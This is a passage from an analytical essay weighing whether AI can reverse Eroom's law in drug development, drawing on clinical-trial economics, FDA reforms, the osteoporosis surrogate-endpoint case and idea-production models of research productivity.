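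The 2026 contest measured progress on this task by asking teams to predict the effects of turning down 300 genes in three unfamiliar cell lines. The Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技, in *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), found that the leading teams all started with results from real experiments in other cells and adjusted them. Their models had learned what cells have in common but much less about what makes each kind different. In the validation round, the ten leading models predicted that the responses to turning down a given gene would have a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89 between cell types, but the measured similarity was 0.55.

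Even a perfect virtual cell would predict how cells behave, not how patients respond. Kimmel notes that researchers often use cancer cell lines with 200 chromosomes, and wonders whether those count as human. A model trained on such cells would accurately reproduce their faults. Scannell makes this complaint about some early AI drug companies. According to Axios' *The race to build a virtual cell* (2026), the near-term aim is to filter out weak ideas early, not to replace animal studies or clinical trials.

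### The record of earlier tools

Amodei's argument is hard to reconcile with the past. By his estimate of about one major discovery a year, biologists made around sixty between 1950 and 2010, yet drugs per dollar fell a hundredfold. In those years they learned to make human proteins in bacteria, breed animals with altered genes and sequence DNA in bulk. CRISPR gene editing arrived just after the decline ended, and drugs per dollar have stayed roughly flat since.

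Sequencing shows how far a tool can improve without a matching improvement in medicine. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, the science writer Niko McCarty notes that the price of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. Biologists still often can't predict which genes to edit to make a cell do what they want. If sixty discoveries in sixty years didn't raise the number of drugs developed per dollar, it isn't obvious why another sixty in six years would.

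This makes it hard to believe that everything else in medicine mostly follows from tool discoveries. The tools may still have been useful. Companies also faced more competition from old drugs and stricter demands for evidence, and they might have done even worse without better tools.

Amodei's defenders could reply that new tools make new kinds of treatment possible, and that a simple count of drugs understates their value. Insulin made in bacteria, antibody drugs and mRNA vaccines all support this, and Amodei is forecasting better health, not a number of approvals. But to offset a hundredfold decline under Eroom's law, the average new drug of 2010 would have to do a hundred times as much good as the average new drug of the 1950s, a decade that produced several major antibiotics and the first antipsychotics. Kimmel himself says that new drugs have tended to serve increasingly narrow groups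 of patients.

They could also point to delays. The first CRISPR treatment reached patients outside trials about eleven years after researchers showed that CRISPR could be used as an editing tool. Perturb-seq, the method behind many virtual cells, dates from 2016, but Kimmel says it was initially too unreliable for large experiments. It labels each genetic change with a DNA barcode, but researchers could initially identify the change in only about half of the cells. With five changes per cell, that would leave about 3% of cells correctly labelled (1/2^5). Two of Kimmel's scientists can now produce data on a million cells in an afternoon.

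Such long delays explain the modest results of recent tools fairly well, but not the modest results of genetically altered mice or proteins made in bacteria, which researchers had by the early 1980s. If a tool usually takes a decade or more to yield a drug, ten times as many tools would yield few extra drugs within Amodei's timetable of 5 to 10 years, unless the delay shrinks. Amodei expects it to shrink, partly because he thinks very effective drugs will get through trials faster.

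The most promising reply is that earlier tools produced more data without adding researchers to interpret it. A sequencing machine can't form a hypothesis or notice that two odd results are related, whereas AI would supply both the tools and the researchers. This seems to fit McCarty's remark that our ability to read DNA has outstripped our ability to understand it.

But the research workforce grew too. Drug industry spending rose about a hundredfold, and McCarty puts the number of US life-science researchers at more than 500,000, yet the number of drugs approved each year barely changed. He also attributes much of the gap in understanding to missing measurements, since most methods show a cell at a single moment and not how it changes over time. Still, Amodei's claim is about the few most talented researchers, and no past expansion multiplied their number by ten, let alone a thousand. The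 drug record therefore can't rule out that such an increase would work.

### What nobody has measured

Amodei cites AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as early evidence of what AI can do in biology. An article in Transformer, a publication about AI, draws a different lesson from it, that AI can't learn how a disease develops in a living body if nobody has recorded it. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a huge and tidy collection of structures that biologists had worked out over decades, and biologists already had ways to check its answers. Nobody has a comparable collection for cancer. A biopsy captures some of a tumour's cells at one moment, and measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so researchers can't watch the same cells evolve.

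Old records won't fill the gap easily. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, whom the article quotes, says the field has "piles and piles of data" but doesn't know how to clean it up, or even whether it can. Collecting more data of the same kind may not help either. Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn’t Need More Data*, argues that biologists need instruments that work quickly, keep the cell alive and measure many things at once. Existing tools can do any two of these, but not all three.

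Transformer anticipates the enthusiast's argument that superintelligent systems will design better experiments, need fewer measurements, find patterns in forgotten datasets and simulate the body from first principles. The prediction about simulation is the least convincing, because nobody has equations for the human body like those meteorologists have for the atmosphere, or even a full list of what the body contains.

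Amodei could give a better answer to the missing-data objection, because his virtual biologist would collect new data and could invent the instruments that Plesa wants. The objection is strong against AI that only analyses existing records, but much weaker against AI that runs laboratories. McCarty calls the remaining difficulty a chicken-and-egg problem, because AI would make experiments faster, but researchers need faster experiments to train AI good enough to help.

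Running a laboratory also takes more than good ideas. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose team spent six months on a failing project before finding that a chemical from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. To find this, a robot would have needed to pick up the dish and notice an oily film on the surface. Kimmel told Transformer that robots still struggle with most laboratory work, although he thinks much better AI could help.

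The time a test takes is harder to reduce. Researchers in Kimmel's own field need to know whether a treatment extends life, and he says there is no practical way to scale up measurements of how long primates live. Running a thousand such studies in parallel would make the answer more precise but wouldn't produce it sooner. Researchers could instead use a surrogate endpoint, such as a marker in the blood, but they would first need long studies to show that the marker predicts lifespan.

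### Amodei's position in 2026

Amodei's next long essay, in January 2026, was mainly about the dangers of AI, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June, returned to medicine. In it, Amodei says we don't know exactly how AI will accelerate biomedicine, but he expects many more drug candidates, larger benefits from each drug, candidates for diseases that nobody has ever treated successfully, and new forms of therapy. On Scannell's argument, the extra candidates would be worth the least. The larger benefits would matter much more, and Amodei attributes them to better optimisation and "perhaps" a better understanding of the biology.

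Amodei also gives more concrete examples of how AI could replace tests, such as by predicting toxicity without testing every drug in several animal species, choosing doses more accurately and developing surrogate endpoints. Toxicity is a sensible place to start, because researchers can check predictions against the known effects of many drugs in people. They have no such record for most treatments of ageing or Alzheimer's disease, where he thinks surrogate endpoints are particularly important.

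He also admitted in 2026 that AI companies, including his own, "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". This is consistent with his forecast, because the 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI exists. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and in June 2026 he thought it was likely if the trend in AI capabilities lasted another year or two. His main worry about medicine is now that regulators will be too slow. He says drug candidates typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and that without reform AI will "jam or overload" it.

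## The view that human trials and institutions set the pace

Teslo agrees with Amodei that the path to approval is too slow, but she thinks he is wrong about why. Her essay responds to an interview in which Patel said that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei replied that trials would get much faster as AI became better at designing drugs, and might take only a year.

According to Teslo, this confuses a trial's chance of success with its duration. Better-designed drugs would fail less often, but a company with an excellent drug still has to recruit patients at many sites, work out what regulators want, ship refrigerated vials across several states and wait for patients to get better or worse. Most of this takes as long for a good drug as for a bad one. She compares the problem to London's housing shortage, which persists even though people have known for centuries how to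 build houses.

Teslo doubts that AI trained mostly on cells and animals can design drugs that work so reliably that trials become a formality. It needs data from people, and the best source is the small early trials meant for learning. Those trials are quick enough to repeat and improve, so she wants many more of them. Phase 3 trials would remain slow however confident everyone was in the drug. For a chronic disease, a company may have to wait years to see whether its drug prevents disability, organ failure or death.

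### A good animal model and few new drugs

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers can reproduce it in rats by removing their ovaries, and drugs that protect the rats' bones tend to work in women. Teslo reports that 83.7% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. She counts only two drug candidates in late-stage development, even though more than 10 million Americans have the disease, which should make it attractive to companies.

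She blames the cost of the trials. Fractures are uncommon even in high-risk women, and they depend on falls as well as bone strength. A Phase 3 trial therefore typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

The success rate depends on how the disease is defined. Pharmaceutical Technology cites a benchmark of 83% from the data company GlobalData for postmenopausal osteoporosis, but reports 67% for osteoporosis as a whole. Decent older drugs give companies another reason to stay away. *Proxy Praxis*, the Institute for Progress' history of the case, notes that doctors prescribe older, weaker drugs more often than the most effective ones. Romosozumab, approved in 2019, reached few patients because of its price, its injections and a warning about heart risks. Osteoporosis therefore also fits Scannell and Bosley's account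 of why good laboratory models, such as those for ulcer drugs, fall out of use.

Teslo has broader evidence that long trials discourage investment. A 2015 study of cancer research that she cites found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private R&D investment than solid tumours. The FDA accepted quick surrogate endpoints in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but only about half for solid tumours. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises R&D investment by 7 to 23%. If this is right, better drug design alone would draw money towards diseases with short trials, and ageing would continue to lag.

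### Twelve years to approve a familiar measurement

The obvious remedy for osteoporosis trials was to measure bone density instead of fractures. Doctors had used bone density routinely since the 1980s, and almost every osteoporosis trial had recorded it. In 2013 a group of academics started a project called SABRE to show that bone density could stand in for fractures. They eventually pooled data on more than 150,000 participants in 50 trials and found that drugs that raised bone density more tended to prevent more fractures.

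Regulators had reason to be careful. Fluoride had once raised bone density without preventing fractures, because it also made bones more brittle. Even so, the slow parts were getting the data and the FDA's answer, not the science. According to the Institute for Progress, SABRE's researchers spent years tracing datasets that had changed owners in mergers and negotiating permission to use them. They first applied to the FDA in 2018 and received an answer in December 2025. The project had about $2 million in funding, some from the National Dairy Council. Drug companies had little reason to pay more, since their competitors would benefit equally.

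The FDA (2025) now accepts the change in hip bone density over 24 months as evidence of benefit in Phase 3 trials for postmenopausal women at risk of fracture. The Institute for Progress estimates that such trials could need only 500 to 1,000 patients, take less than 18 months and cost under $100 million. Entera Bio (2026) plans one with about 750 women and a 12-month measurement. The trial was due to start in late 2026 and report in the second half of 2028, so recruitment and other work still take up a good part of the time. The drug is also an unusually easy case because it is a tablet form of teriparatide, and Entera Bio can rely partly on more than 20 years of experience with the injected version.

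Scannell distinguishes engineering problems, which better technology can solve, from problems that require institutions to change. The title of Lubroth's interview with him calls the difficulties of drug development "sociotechnical". SABRE's difficulties were mostly institutional, since the measurement worked and the data already existed. AI might still have helped a little, though it couldn't have made a company release its data. One of the project's leaders said that extra staff to handle the data would have sped the project up, and AI could do some of that work cheaply.

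### What faster discovery would save

*Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a report for the US health department, estimates that companies spend an average of $172.7 million out of pocket on each drug that succeeds. Work before human trials accounts for 7% of this, the three clinical phases for 68%, and studies after approval for 24%. If AI made all the work before human trials free, it would save only 7%. If it doubled the clinical success rate from 10% to 20%, companies would need to put five drugs into trials for each approval instead of ten.

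These two calculations suggest that validity matters far more than throughput. However, the 7% share for non-clinical work leaves out the drugs that fail, and companies pay for many more failures at that stage than in late trials. For each approval, they take about 12 projects through non-clinical work but fewer than two drugs through Phase 3. When Sertkaya and Berger include failures and the cost of tying up capital for years, the non-clinical share rises to 40%.

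The table uses their figures for each phase to estimate spending per approved drug. The estimate includes spending on drugs that failed, but leaves out the cost of capital, review fees and studies after approval.

| Change | Spending per approved drug | Drugs per dollar, relative to now |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $451 million | 1 |
| Non-clinical work becomes free | $312 million | 1.4 |
| Phase 2 success rate doubles, from 36% to 72% | $303 million | 1.5 |
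| Trials cost a tenth as much | $170 million | 2.7 |
| All three | $23 million | 19 |

Doubling the success rate saves only a third of the money because each approved drug still has to pass its own Phase 3 trials, which are the most expensive. Making non-clinical work free would save almost as much, but AI is unlikely to make animal studies free, so the actual saving would probably be smaller. The estimate of that saving is also shaky because Sertkaya and Berger had no direct data on non-clinical costs. They assumed that these were 44.6% of clinical costs, a ratio based partly on figures that anonymous companies had volunteered.

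Of the three changes, cheaper trials help most, but alone they offset only about 13 of the 60 years of decline under Eroom's law. Together, the three changes offset much more because each reduces a cost that would otherwise limit the gains from the others.

The same is true of time. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a process gets faster:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

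where p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. According to ASPE's *Drug Development*, the health department's summary of the same report, non-clinical work takes about 31 months and the clinical phase about 95. That makes 126 months in all, so p for non-clinical work is about 0.25. Making this work ten times faster would speed up the whole process by a factor of only 1.28, and making it instant would raise that to 1.33. If the clinical phase took one year, by contrast, the process would be 2.9 times as fast with no improvement in the laboratory, and about 8 times as fast if laboratory work also sped up tenfold.

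Amdahl's law describes how long one drug takes to develop, but companies can run trials of many drugs at once. A clinical phase of eight years would therefore delay a surge in new medicines without preventing it. The delay still matters for Amodei's timetable of 5 to 10 years, because at the current pace only drugs that entered trials in the first two years or so would reach the market by the end of the tenth.

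### Whether better drugs need shorter trials

Amdahl's law also assumes that speeding up one part leaves the others unchanged, which Amodei disputes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that AI will produce drugs with larger effects, which need smaller and cheaper trials and can qualify for faster approval. He also wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments, so that companies can use the simulations as soon as they work. One of his examples is a synthetic control arm, in which researchers compare treated patients with a modelled group and so recruit fewer people.

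The statistics support him on large effects. Suppose a trial divides women equally between a drug and a placebo and counts fractures. By a standard formula, researchers need to see about 250 fractures to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that prevents 30% of them. For a drug that prevents half, they need about 65. A drug that prevented every fracture could pass the usual test of significance after six, all in the placebo group. Teslo is right that confidence in a drug doesn't shorten its trial, but a drug that deserves great confidence often has a large effect, which can shorten the trial a lot.

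Amodei's example in *Machines of Loving Grace* was the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators authorised in about nine months. The vaccines worked extremely well, but their trials were still large. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled more than 43,000 people in theirs, and had 170 cases of COVID-19 to analyse within four months because the virus was spreading so quickly. Trials for most diseases produce results more slowly. Even if a treatment prevented Alzheimer's disease perfectly, researchers would have to wait for people in the trial's control group to become ill.

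Good existing drugs make large effects harder to show, because researchers often have to compare a new drug with the best current treatment. If an old drug already prevents half of all fractures, a new one that prevents three quarters is a big improvement. But both groups in the trial will have few fractures, so it needs more patients or more time.

Safety is a more serious problem for short trials, because a trial can show a large benefit without revealing a rare harm. Merck's osteoporosis drug odanacatib met its goals for effectiveness in a programme that lasted 12 years and enrolled more than 16,000 women, but Merck abandoned it after a later analysis showed an increased risk of stroke. A trial of 750 women would probably have missed that risk. As a rule of thumb, if none of 750 people has a particular side effect, researchers can only be fairly sure that it affects fewer than one person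 in 250. Better toxicity predictions would reduce the danger, and regulators could require companies to keep monitoring patients after approval.

Teslo acknowledges that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, but she doesn't consider this a general solution. A reader of her Asimov Press essay objects that she has the wrong kind of AI in mind. The reader argues that a system as capable as the best researchers might invent much faster ways to get data, such as accurate simulations or lab-grown organs made from a patient's own cells. In the reader's view, slow trials would be much less necessary if such a system could predict with 99% confidence that its results would carry over to people.

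It is hard to know whether the figure is really 99%. Researchers would have to compare many predictions with what later happened to patients, which is why the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) says regulators should test models against patients' outcomes, not just against other models. Transformer describes a circular problem in which AI could help validate the biomarkers that would shorten trials, but would first need data from trials run at their current speed. SABRE suggests that this problem is sometimes less severe because the data may already exist, though hardly any such trials exist for ageing.

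### More candidates for the same trials

If AI makes discovery cheaper before trials get cheaper, more drug candidates will compete for the same trial budgets. Century of Bio reports that Ben Liu, who runs the drug developer Formation Bio, once offered a promising academic candidate to a large drug company, and the company replied, "We already have more good drugs discovered than we can afford to prosecute."

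Century of Bio, written by an investor in young biotech companies, accepts that trial costs are the main cause of Eroom's law but argues that better discovery is still worth funding. Small companies now start about two thirds of Phase 1 trials and usually sell their drugs before Phase 3. For them, non-clinical work makes up about 30% of spending through Phase 2, so cheaper discovery could improve their returns considerably. Large companies have also spent over $1 trillion on acquisitions since 2010, which suggests that they don't have all the drugs they want. They may turn down merely good candidates and pay heavily for exceptional ones. In that case, AI would help if it improved the best candidates, but more candidates of the usual quality would mostly add to the backlog.

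For common diseases, the cost of enrolling and following each patient is probably a bigger constraint on trials than the supply of patients. Sertkaya and Berger's averages imply that companies enrol about 5,300 people in trials for each approved drug, including the people in trials of drugs that fail. At about 50 approvals a year, that is roughly 270,000 people. Ten times as many approvals would require about 2.7 million, or less than 1% of the US population, and companies can also recruit abroad. Rare diseases could run short of patients much sooner. Regeneron's co-founder says that enrolling and following one person cost about $10,000 when the company began in 1988 and can now cost $500,000. Century of Bio suggests that if trials became ten times cheaper and many of them five times faster, approvals might rise from about 50 a year to 500, partly because small companies could afford to finish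 developing their own drugs.

### Changes at the FDA

The FDA is trying to speed up trials. Teslo's preferred model for early trials is Australia, where an ethics committee approves most of them and the company only notifies the regulator. Industry leaders told her that sites there can start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as sites in the United States. American trials typically need both a review board's approval and an application to the FDA. The FDA hasn't gone as far as Australia, but it has launched a pilot programme in which it reviews parts of an application as companies finish them. It has also clarified how much manufacturing data it needs before a first human trial, which it says can save companies 6 to 12 months. The wider initiative, Operation TrialBlazer, is meant to shorten early trial timelines by up to a year, according to BioSpace's *HHS debuts unprecedented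 initiative to restore American leadership in clinical trials*. A year is less than a tenth of the 126 months that a drug takes on average, but quicker early trials would also give researchers and AI systems human data sooner.

The biggest change for late-stage trials came in February 2026, when two senior FDA officials, Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, announced that one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence would normally be enough for approval. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* notes that the law has allowed this since 1997, and that the FDA already often approved cancer and rare-disease drugs on a single trial. AJMC therefore expects the policy to matter most for common diseases. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

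In Sertkaya and Berger's data, the average drug goes through 2.66 Phase 3 trials. Dropping one would save roughly $58 million per approved drug, including the cost of failures, or about 13% of the $451 million in the table. It often wouldn't save much time, because companies can run both trials at once. At the usual threshold, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing to work in two, so with only one trial, the confirmatory evidence has to make up for a much higher false-positive rate. That higher rate would matter less if AI raised the share of good drugs entering Phase 3, and more if AI added many doubtful ones.

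No single reform is likely to transform the cost of developing drugs. ASPE estimates that a more efficient FDA review process would lower average development costs by 27%, flexible trial designs by 23%, and surrogate endpoints by 13%. The 13% is an average over all diseases, so it understates how much a good surrogate can save for a disease like osteoporosis.

### Bottlenecks in the rest of science

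Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, extended this kind of argument to science as a whole in *Could AI slow science?* (2025). They compare using AI to produce more research to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay. Scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, but by the available measures progress has been steady at best. In one survey, for example, researchers comparing Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, although science had far more people and money by then. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that all such measures are flawed.

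They doubt that the easy discoveries have run out, because new tools keep opening new fields. They suspect that the volume of papers is part of the problem. Scientists can read only so many, so when too many are published, they fall back on work that is already famous and overlook unusual ideas. Universities make this worse by rewarding researchers for the number of papers they publish. AI makes papers easier to write, and it has also introduced mistakes. The two researchers have collected errors in the use of machine learning from more than 600 papers in 30 fields. They also worry that accurate predictions could lead scientists to keep bad theories, as happened when astronomers predicted the planets' movements quite well with the Earth at the centre of the universe.

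Some evidence supports the concern about unusual ideas. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025) cites a study in which research that used AI moved towards problems with plenty of data and away from raising new questions. Scientists who used AI also published 67% more papers than their peers and received three times as many citations. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* cautions that these career benefits are only correlations, since ambitious scientists may have adopted AI first.

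A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the 2025 essay is about AI much like the language models of that July, while the forecasts it disputes are about very different future systems. This is a good objection to the part about attention, because human readers are the bottleneck there and AI that could read every paper and check it reliably might remove it. Faster reading would not, however, shorten a trial that has to wait for patients to fracture bones. The objection is also weaker against the part about careers, since universities could keep rewarding the wrong things however good AI became.

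Their later essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), focuses more on how people might remove such bottlenecks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit the speed of its effects. They agree that clinical trials, one of their examples, hold back new medicines, but complain that people often stop at this observation when it should be the "starting point". They would then ask what prevents companies from testing drugs by simulation and how regulators could work differently.

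Teslo would presumably agree, since she ends her essay with proposals for reform. Amodei wants reform too, so the three positions are closer than the argument over one-year trials suggests. They differ most over how much will change without reform. Institutions can move at very different speeds. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery, but the FDA took seven years to qualify a bone measurement that doctors had used since the 1980s.

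## The view that a vast AI workforce can outrun falling productivity

If Eroom's law is simply a case of diminishing returns, a large enough AI workforce could raise the number of new drugs even if each unit of research kept yielding less. This increase would not require better disease models or faster regulators.

### Falling productivity in other fields

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence of diminishing returns across many fields. It treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces, and reports that research productivity has fallen in every case it examines. Its main example is Moore's law, where doubling chip density came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

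In an earlier version of their paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimate that research productivity in chips halved about every ten years, which is close to the pace of Eroom's law. The rates are similar partly because of how the paper measures progress. It counts every doubling of chip density as the same amount of progress, however many transistors that adds, but measures drug progress by the number of approvals. Drug research would look much worse if the paper had instead measured percentage growth in the number of available drugs.

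"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort on drugs by dividing the industry's R&D spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that a pay rise doesn't count as extra research. Between 1970 and 2014, this effective number of researchers rose about ninefold. New drugs per effective researcher fell by a factor of 11 up to 2007, then partly recovered, leaving an overall fall by a factor of five. On average, productivity halved every 20 years, compared with every nine years in Eroom's law. Most of the difference comes from the recovery, since productivity halved about every 11 years up to 2007.

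Drug approvals are a crude measure of progress, so Bloom and colleagues also compared the years of life saved from particular diseases with the number of scientific papers about them. For cancer, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. For breast cancer, the figure fell from around 16 to less than one.

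These results depend heavily on what counts as research. From 1975 to 2006, productivity against all cancers fell by a factor of almost five if only papers on clinical trials count, but by a factor of just 1.2 if all papers do. Productivity also rose until the mid-1980s and only then fell, which is odd if researchers find the easiest ideas first. And if pressure to publish now leads scientists to split the same work into more papers, counting papers exaggerates both the growth in research and the fall in its productivity.

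### The idea-production equation

Economists often describe this pattern with an equation for the production of ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use this form:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology. For a whole economy, economists usually measure it by total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and capital produces.
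- S is research effort, in effective researchers.
- α is a constant that sets the scale.
- λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work.
- β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Steady growth requires S to rise every year, and in the long run technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, following Bloom and colleagues. With these values, if research effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year, a little less than the US economy has averaged.

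A field can have a low β even though its research productivity is falling fast. Bloom and colleagues put β at 0.2 for chips, against more than 3 for the economy as a whole. Chip research became harder quickly because chips were improving by about 35% a year. Drug research has a much worse record, since it became harder while approvals stayed level. Bloom and colleagues give no β for drugs, because a count of approvals isn't a growth rate, so their results don't show how steeply returns would diminish if drug research sped up.

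### Why falling returns drew money into AI

Research effort can keep growing only if someone pays for it. In his interview with Kimmel, Patel pointed out that AI scaling laws and Eroom's law both show diminishing returns, yet investors have responded to them in opposite ways. AI companies have raised exponentially more money, while biotech valuations have fallen.

Kimmel gave two reasons. The first is that investors expect the value of better AI to rise faster than its cost, because a system that could do most office work would be worth far more than one that fell slightly short. By contrast, drugs that cost more to develop haven't brought in correspondingly more revenue. The second reason is that an AI company can sell one general model in many markets, whereas a drug company that has developed a treatment for one disease is little closer to treating the next.

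The second reason supports the case for outrunning Eroom's law, because drug companies may not have to finance the AI workforce themselves. If AI companies build general models to write software and do office work, drug companies can rent those models.

Still, the comparison with scaling laws is loose. A scaling law relates performance to the size of the input, so a company can move along the curve as fast as it can raise money. Eroom's law describes a trend over time, so a drug company that doubled its budget in 1980 didn't necessarily reach the lower productivity of 1989 any sooner.

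### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the AI research workforce to grow far faster than the number of human researchers, which grows by about 4% a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would contribute as much. When they wrote, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If both trends last until AI contributes as much research as humans do, AI research effort could then grow at least 25-fold a year.

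They conclude that AI would probably drive a century of technological progress in a decade, which they call a "technology explosion". This requires research effort to rise about 620-fold over the decade. Because λ is 0.75, progress ten times as fast needs 21.5 times the effort (10^(1/0.75)). Ideas also become harder to find ten times as fast, so effort has to keep growing by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years.

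Even their cautious scenario goes well beyond that. It assumes that training runs stop growing and AI doesn't accelerate its own development, but that AI research effort still grows fivefold a year for a decade, or about ten-million-fold in total. By their equation, this would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress at the present rate.

The calculation so far covers only thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments that nobody can speed up, such as human drug trials. They therefore split research effort into thinking and physical inputs, and give thinking a weight of 0.7 because wages make up about 70% of US research spending. If physical inputs don't grow, their equation implies that thinking has to grow about 7,000-fold to produce a century of progress in a decade. They allow for 10,000-fold growth, which is still far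 below ten million.

This calculation assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. In a footnote, they consider a more pessimistic version, credited to Phil Trammell, in which researchers first do the tasks that can be done in parallel and then mostly wait for experiments. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They admit that in this version "the case no longer seems clear".

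They make two further arguments about physical limits. First, overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computing and simulation could deliver a century of progress even if medicine delivered none. This can't support a forecast about medicine, and they expect drug development to speed up less than most fields. Second, AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing each important experiment and analysing the results, while companies invested in many more laboratories and robots. This is a good reason to expect faster preclinical research, but a weaker reason to expect faster human trials.

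### What a 25-fold rise would offset

Under Eroom's law, spending has to grow by about 8% a year, doubling every nine years, to keep drug approvals steady. A 25-fold rise in inputs is about 4.6 doublings, enough to offset about 42 years of decline. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, AI research effort could grow that much in a single year.

This argument works only if AI labour can replace everything a research dollar buys. Much of the money for trials pays for clinics, scans, nurses and drug manufacturing. The table shows what happens if thinking becomes free but each new drug still needs the same amount of everything else, at the same prices.

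| Share of spending that goes on thinking | Drugs per dollar, relative to now | Years of decline offset |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 5 |
| 50% | 2 | 9 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 16 |
| 90% | 10 | 30 |
| 96% | 25 | 42 |

The 70% that MacAskill and Moorhouse use is an average for all US research, and it includes the wages of people who do physical work. The share of thinking in drug research is probably well below 70%. If so, unlimited free thinking would offset less than 16 years of decline, unless it also reduced the testing needed per successful drug. Better drug candidates and better tests could reduce that testing, so whether the AI workforce improves them matters more than how large it is.

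### Easy targets or tighter rules

The rest of the calculation depends on whether productivity falls with time or with progress. The idea-production equation assumes that it falls with progress. Since the industry developed roughly 1,200 drugs during about 6.7 halvings, productivity would then halve with about every 180 new drugs. If companies used up easy targets ten times as fast, the next halving would come in under a year. They would then need to more than double their research effort every year to hold that pace.

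If the decline came purely from rules that tighten over the years, productivity would still halve every nine years no matter how many drugs companies developed. Research effort would have to grow by only 8% a year to keep the output of new drugs steady, and faster growth would increase it.

An AI workforce that could replace every input would more than offset the decline in productivity, whichever of the two causes is responsible. If the decline comes from using up drug targets, research effort growing 25-fold a year could sustain approvals at about 42 times the old pace, and fivefold growth could sustain about 21 times. The cause matters much more if something stops the inputs from growing.

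The decline probably has a mixture of causes. Competition from cheap generics grows with progress, and the scandals that lead regulators to tighten their rules might also come more often if companies launched more drugs. Neither the depletion of targets nor tighter regulation alone explains why the decline stopped around 2010, when companies were still using up targets and regulators hadn't gone back to the rules of 1950. The move into rare diseases may have given companies a new supply of easier targets.

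### How far thinking can replace experiments

When two inputs can only partly replace each other, economists often use a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

Y = [a × T^ρ + (1 − a) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here Y is research output, T is thinking, E is experiments, and a is the weight on thinking. Y, T and E all start at 1. If σ is 1, the formula takes the form that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, and output can grow without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so T^ρ shrinks toward zero as thinking grows. With experiments fixed at 1, output then can't exceed (1 − a)^(1/ρ).

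With equal weights and a σ of about 0.83, ρ is −0.2, so unlimited thinking would raise output by at most a factor of 0.5^(−5), or 32. The table shows this ceiling for other values of σ, again with equal weights and fixed experiments.

| σ | Output with 25 times the thinking | With ten million times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 3.9 | 26 | 32 |
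| 0.91 | 4.4 | about 170 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 5 | about 3,200 | no limit |

A 25-fold rise in thinking increases output less than proportionally, and the choice of σ makes only a modest difference. With a ten-million-fold rise, output depends almost entirely on σ. An estimate of σ based on ordinary changes in research budgets would therefore have to be extremely precise to be much use in predicting the output of an AI workforce as large as the one MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

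A ceiling also makes any gain against Eroom's law temporary. A 32-fold rise in output offsets five halvings of productivity, or 45 years of decline at the historical rate. If the decline comes from using up targets, those five halvings would take about 900 new drugs. Starting at 32 times the old approval rate and slowing as productivity fell, companies would produce that many in roughly 13 years, and approvals would then be back to the old rate.

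### Which tasks still hold research back

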